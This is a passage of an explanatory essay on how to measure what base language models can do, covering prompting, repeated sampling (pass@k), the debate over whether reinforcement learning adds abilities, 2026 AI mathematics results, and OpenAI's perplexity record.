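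Part of the gap comes from the many errors that software makes when it reads scans of old pages. In Levine's experiments, training on such text was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. More recent cut-offs would allow cleaner and larger training sets. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models with up to four billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of dated web text with monthly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. Researchers could test such models on many smaller discoveries from the years after each cut-off, which would also give a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

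In May 2026, a stronger AI system, built by OpenAI, disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, called this real conceptual progress but said that the AI, unlike Einstein, had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The result shows how little one can infer from the failures of small models. It doesn't establish what prediction alone can do, because OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning.

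A failure would mean more if it persisted across a series of base models of increasing size. Suppose the larger models became good at solving physics problems from before their cut-off, and could follow the later theory when someone explained it, but never came closer to proposing it. That would be evidence that prediction on this kind of text doesn't teach a model to find new theories. But a single base model that reached the theory without leaks or hints would be enough to show that it can happen.

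## Why ordinary tests can misjudge what a base model can do

A base model can fail a test even though it has the ability the test is meant to measure, because it continues the text as its likely author would, whether or not that gives the right answer. If the text so far looks like the work of someone careless, the best prediction is often another careless mistake.

### Weak prompts get weak answers

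In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) tested a model trained only to predict the text of Lichess games. The model won about 70% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, but only 17% when Karvonen began each game with 20 random moves. Unfamiliar positions could explain the drop, but the model may also have predicted weaker moves because the random opening made the players look terrible. The game records contained no ratings, yet a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the players were strong or weak, presumably because this information helps to predict their moves.

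Karvonen then shifted the model's internal state in the direction that separates strong players from weak ones, and the model won 43% of its games after the same kind of random opening. The model had not learned any more chess between the tests, so the earlier test had understated how well it could play those positions.

With ordinary language models, the simplest remedy is a better prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave school-level word problems to PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion weights. Each prompt began with eight solved examples. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples gave only the answers, and 57% when they also showed the working. Eight examples can't teach much arithmetic, but they made a worked solution the likely continuation, and writing out the working gave the model more steps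 in which to calculate.

This kind of elicitation is better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The model has the ability if even one prompt out of fifty works without giving away the answer. If all fifty fail, the model may lack it, or nobody may have found the right prompt.

### Counting rare successes

Another way to look for a hidden ability is to let the model try many times. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

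1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each try is p = 0.001, one try almost always fails. A hundred tries give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, a thousand give 63%, and five thousand give over 99%. Researchers average the chance of at least one success in k tries over all the problems in a test and call the result pass@k.

The tries have to differ from one another, so the near-zero temperature that helped the chess models would not work here. The model would write the same answer every time, so a thousand tries would reveal no more than one.

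A very weak model can score much higher when it gets many tries at each problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to a Pythia base model with only 160 million weights. It solved 0.27% of the problems with one try each and 57% with 10,000 tries each.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

Repeated sampling let researchers test the old question of whether post-training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries before reinforcement learning and nine times in ten afterwards. The training has made the model far more useful, but the model could already produce the solution without it.

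Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions of the same models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The training rewarded answers that a program could check, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one try per problem, but as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries.

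A base model can score lower than a trained model with one try per problem but higher with many. Suppose the trained model always solves six out of ten problems and never solves the other four. It scores 60% however many tries it gets. Suppose the base model has a 30% chance of solving each of the same six problems on each try, and a 1% chance for each of the other four. It scores 18% on average with one try. With 100 tries, it is almost certain to solve the six and has a 63% chance of solving each of the others at least once, for an average of 85%.

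Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, and narrows the range of solutions it tries. As evidence, they found that the base models gave fairly high probabilities to the reasoning that the trained versions wrote. By contrast, training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model let it solve problems that the base model hadn't solved.

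*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They trained a model from the Chinese Qwen family with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they can only have brought out something the model already had. However, models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, and much of this literature relies on Qwen models, so its findings may not apply to others.

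The strongest contrary result came from Nvidia, where Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the starting model failed every time and the trained one nearly always succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already fairly good, the trained model's advantage shrank or vanished when both models were given many tries, much as Yue's team had found.

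ProRL's starting model had already trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, so the paper doesn't quite show reinforcement learning going beyond a base model. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could also still have a true success rate of about 1%, so a run of failures can't show that an ability is absent. Some of the failures in ProRL may have come from the puzzles' unusual answer formats, which would be quick to learn.

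Artificial tasks avoid some of these problems. Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no pretraining text could have explained them. They taught a model each function, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. The model became able to combine more functions than it had practised with. It did not gain this ability when they trained it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems instead. Reinforcement learning therefore added a real ability to combine things learned separately, the same skill that Abreu's simulated experts had failed to pass on.

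In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue controlled the pretraining as well. On problems like those in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed on its first try, but not more likely to succeed at least once in 128 tries. It improved both when the problems were somewhat harder than those the model had already mastered. The model could carry a method over to another setting only if that setting had appeared at least occasionally in pretraining.

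This helps explain most of the earlier results. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries, so it needs some successes to start from, and it can't extend the model's abilities with problems the model can already solve. By 2026, few of these results supported the claim that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has. But the results come from small models and from training runs much shorter than those used for commercial systems, whose base models outsiders usually can't sample.

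### Lucky guesses and the need for a checker

A success in a thousand tries may also be luck. Yue's tests included the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand tries on average, so with a thousand tries it would have a 63% chance of answering any given problem correctly at least once. Luck probably explains much of the Pythia model's 57% as well, since many competition problems have small whole numbers as answers.

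One way to check for lucky guesses is to mark each problem's samples against the answer to a different problem. Any score the model still gets comes from guessing common answers. Yue and colleagues instead read the model's working. They could judge six of the AIME problems that a base model had solved less than 5% of the time, and five of these had at least one solution with sound reasoning. So luck doesn't explain all the correct answers, though six problems is a very small sample.

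Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the stricter standard more widely in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an answer only if another AI model also judged its reasoning correct. On two years of AIME problems, the reinforcement-trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries. The judging model can make mistakes, and written reasoning needn't match the computation behind it. Claude's account of how it did addition, for example, didn't match. Still, the crossover that Yue's team reported depends partly on what counts as a success.

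Memorization also makes test results harder to interpret. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that a Qwen model, given the first 60% of each question in a popular mathematics test, could complete more than half of the questions word for word. If a model produces an answer once in a hundred tries, it may have partly memorized it.

A sound solution is of little use if nobody can pick it out from the model's other answers. Choosing one answer from a thousand takes about 10 bits of information that the model hasn't supplied. Tests can do the choosing for programs, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof, but most of life has no such checker. Brown and colleagues found that with more tries, the share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing, but taking the most common answer, or letting another model choose, stopped improving after a few hundred. Similarly,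 a pure imitator of Go players that happened to produce move 37 would have had no basis for selecting it over its other tries.

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du did without the checker by changing only how they sampled from a base model. They favoured answers to which the model gave a high probability as a whole, whereas a low temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with "Add", at 60%, or "Factor", at 40%. "Add" has six possible continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. "Factor" has only one, so that answer has the full 40%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to total 100%, so it starts with "Add" 84% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete answers picks the "Factor" answer 98% of the time.

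This method raised a Qwen base model's score from about 50% to 75% on a mathematics test with a single final answer per problem, compared with 79% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, the method scored 57%, slightly better than reinforcement learning's 54%. The sampling takes much more computation than writing one answer, and Qwen's pretraining text contains a lot of worked mathematics. But the method had no information about which answers were right, so this is better evidence of hidden ability than a high score with a thousand tries.

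### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

Luck can't explain the results that AI systems produced in mathematics in 2026, because guessing a number doesn't produce a long proof. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, each point has four neighbours one step away. It has twelve at a distance of five steps, because 3² + 4² = 5², so shrinking the grid until five steps make one unit gives three times as many pairs. Erdős used larger grids and better distances to make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than the number of points. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model showed that some arrangements do, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

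In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results from the internal model that had earlier solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

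These models produced results that no human had, including a proof that mathematicians had missed for 80 years. That proof counts as a novel strategy, even if its ingredients were already in the literature. None of the chess, neuroscience or orbit experiments showed as much.

Because OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, we can't tell from the results, including a published proof, where the ability came from. Pretraining may have supplied the ideas, and post-training the persistence to combine and check them. Or the model may have learned the decisive step only when training rewarded it.

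OpenAI has the base models, so it could test one on the same problems, with the same amount of computation and the same checker. It could also give the base model the finished proof up to the decisive step, then compare the probability of that step with those of other steps an expert might try. A high relative probability would suggest that the model had already learned from prediction to recognise the idea in context. It wouldn't show that the model could have reached that point alone, because the earlier steps of a finished proof already lead towards its conclusion.

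### OpenAI's loss record

The nearest thing to public evidence about those base models is Pachocki's published record of their loss on OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that log-perplexity fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

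If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the true token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. Since the loss is a property of the base model alone, this association suggests that better pretraining helped. But the models also differed in their post-training, so we can't conclude from the record that a loss of 0.76 was enough for the mathematics, or even necessary.

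Nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from the loss in advance, either. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss is an average over every token of the code, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with proofs. One model might reach a loss of 0.76 by getting better at guessing variable names, and another by getting better at following an algorithm.

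The record also has no human baseline. The people who competed with GPT-3 at guessing tokens were tested on web pages, so their scores can't be compared with scores on OpenAI's code. The curve therefore shows how OpenAI's models have improved relative to one another, but not where any of them passed the human level.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the recent part of the curve. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which gives the sevenfold figure. The drop of 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new. METR's other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

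The significance of the bend is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using two years of ordinary research and computing power it had already built. If so, the old rate was unusually slow and the new one may not last. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the bend. METR's comparison with Anthropic's figures somewhat favours gw's account. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less marked, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

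Those figures come from Kaplan's reply, published on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it to limit AI development. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists three objections: loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, developers can change it by altering the mix of training text or the format of the test, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

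The reply gives examples in which loss does not track capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the index (137 against 149), so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order.

The acceleration in OpenAI's loss doesn't show up in broad capability scores either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's accelerates at the same point. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of their own output. A model can improve at this while its loss barely changes, because loss measures how well the model predicts each token of someone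 else's text, without letting it write out its working first. This is a hypothesis, published in a note that METR reviewed less than its usual reports.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up with reasoning models on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which was built from unusual machine-learning tasks. In those tasks, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

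Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the improvement in open models is not explained by loss. The study used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved over the period. The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%.

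The release date reflects every change except the loss, including better post-training and pretraining text that has more mathematics in it without lowering the average loss, so this result doesn't mean that half comes from pretraining and half from reinforcement learning. Ivanov also warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models. Measuring loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead made little difference, which answers one criticism of OpenAI's record, that recent models do well on code because they trained on more of it.

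Ivanov gives an extreme example of how perplexity can fail to reflect a model's capability. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because a Z eventually appears in the test text, but the model could still be arbitrarily capable.

### When a test flatters the model

Tests can also overestimate a model by asking for answers that are easy to guess from ordinary text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Embers of Autoregression*, using models that are now several generations old. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely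 one.

The prediction objective gives a reason to expect this. Suppose the model's decoding is imperfect, and the letters favour a rare word over a common one by 5 to 1. If the common word is 100 times as likely in that sentence, the combined odds favour it by 20 to 1. Choosing the common word would be reasonable when restoring smudged handwriting, but it is a mistake in a cipher test where the rare word is correct. A tester who used only everyday sentences would therefore overrate the model's grasp of the cipher.

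GPT-4 also did better when the task was common. It did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a similar calculation with unfamiliar numbers.

Reasoning before answering helps a lot but didn't at first remove the effect. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, it decoded 92% of the likeliest messages and 47% of the least likely. It also wrote more reasoning for the unlikely ones. Today's models can write and run a short program that decodes any message equally well, so the cipher is no longer much of a test. Models may still favour familiar text in tasks they can't solve by writing a program.

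This matters for novelty because a new idea is usually improbable text. If models were bad at everything improbable, we wouldn't expect them to discover anything. The mathematical results show that models can sometimes overcome this obstacle, at least with post-training, long reasoning and a strict checker. It may still be a serious obstacle for a base model that answers directly.

### Testing a base model more fairly

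An evaluator who wants to know what a model learned in pretraining should look at its probabilities as well as its samples. A ten-token answer in which each token has a probability of one half has an overall probability of about 0.001. An evaluator would need around a thousand samples to see that answer once, but can calculate its exact probability by running the model over the text a single time. BrainBench found abilities in base models this way, without needing them to answer questions.

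The probability a model gives to one wording of a solution is only a lower limit on the probability it gives to the solution, because it may divide its probability between "earned" and "deserved", or between a hundred ways of setting out the same proof. Comparing close alternatives helps, such as a correct step and a tempting wrong one of similar length and style. In some of these pairs, the correct step should sound less natural than the wrong one. Otherwise the test would favor the model, as the cipher experiment did when the correct answer was natural-sounding text.

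The evaluator should also try several styles of prompt, with and without worked examples, at more than one temperature. The evaluator should choose among these on practice problems and then report the score on fresh ones, because the best of fifty prompts will look good on the problems used to choose it. A little further training can reveal more of what the model can already do, but it can also teach the model new skills. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can give the same training to a network with no pretraining, as Vafa and colleagues did with Othello.

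People should get the same task, number of attempts and feedback as the model. Comparing a model that gets a thousand attempts and a checker with a mathematician who gets one attempt and no feedback isn't fair. The human baseline missing from OpenAI's loss record would come from programmers predicting held-out code, ideally including some who know the codebase and some who don't.

An evaluation should report a model's failures as well as its successes. A fixed list of problems makes the failures visible. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof. With open problems, the evaluator has to say how many the model tried, because an impressive proof alone doesn't show whether the system settles one conjecture in ten or one in ten thousand.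 OpenAI published statistics on this with its October results, along with estimates of the computation it had used.
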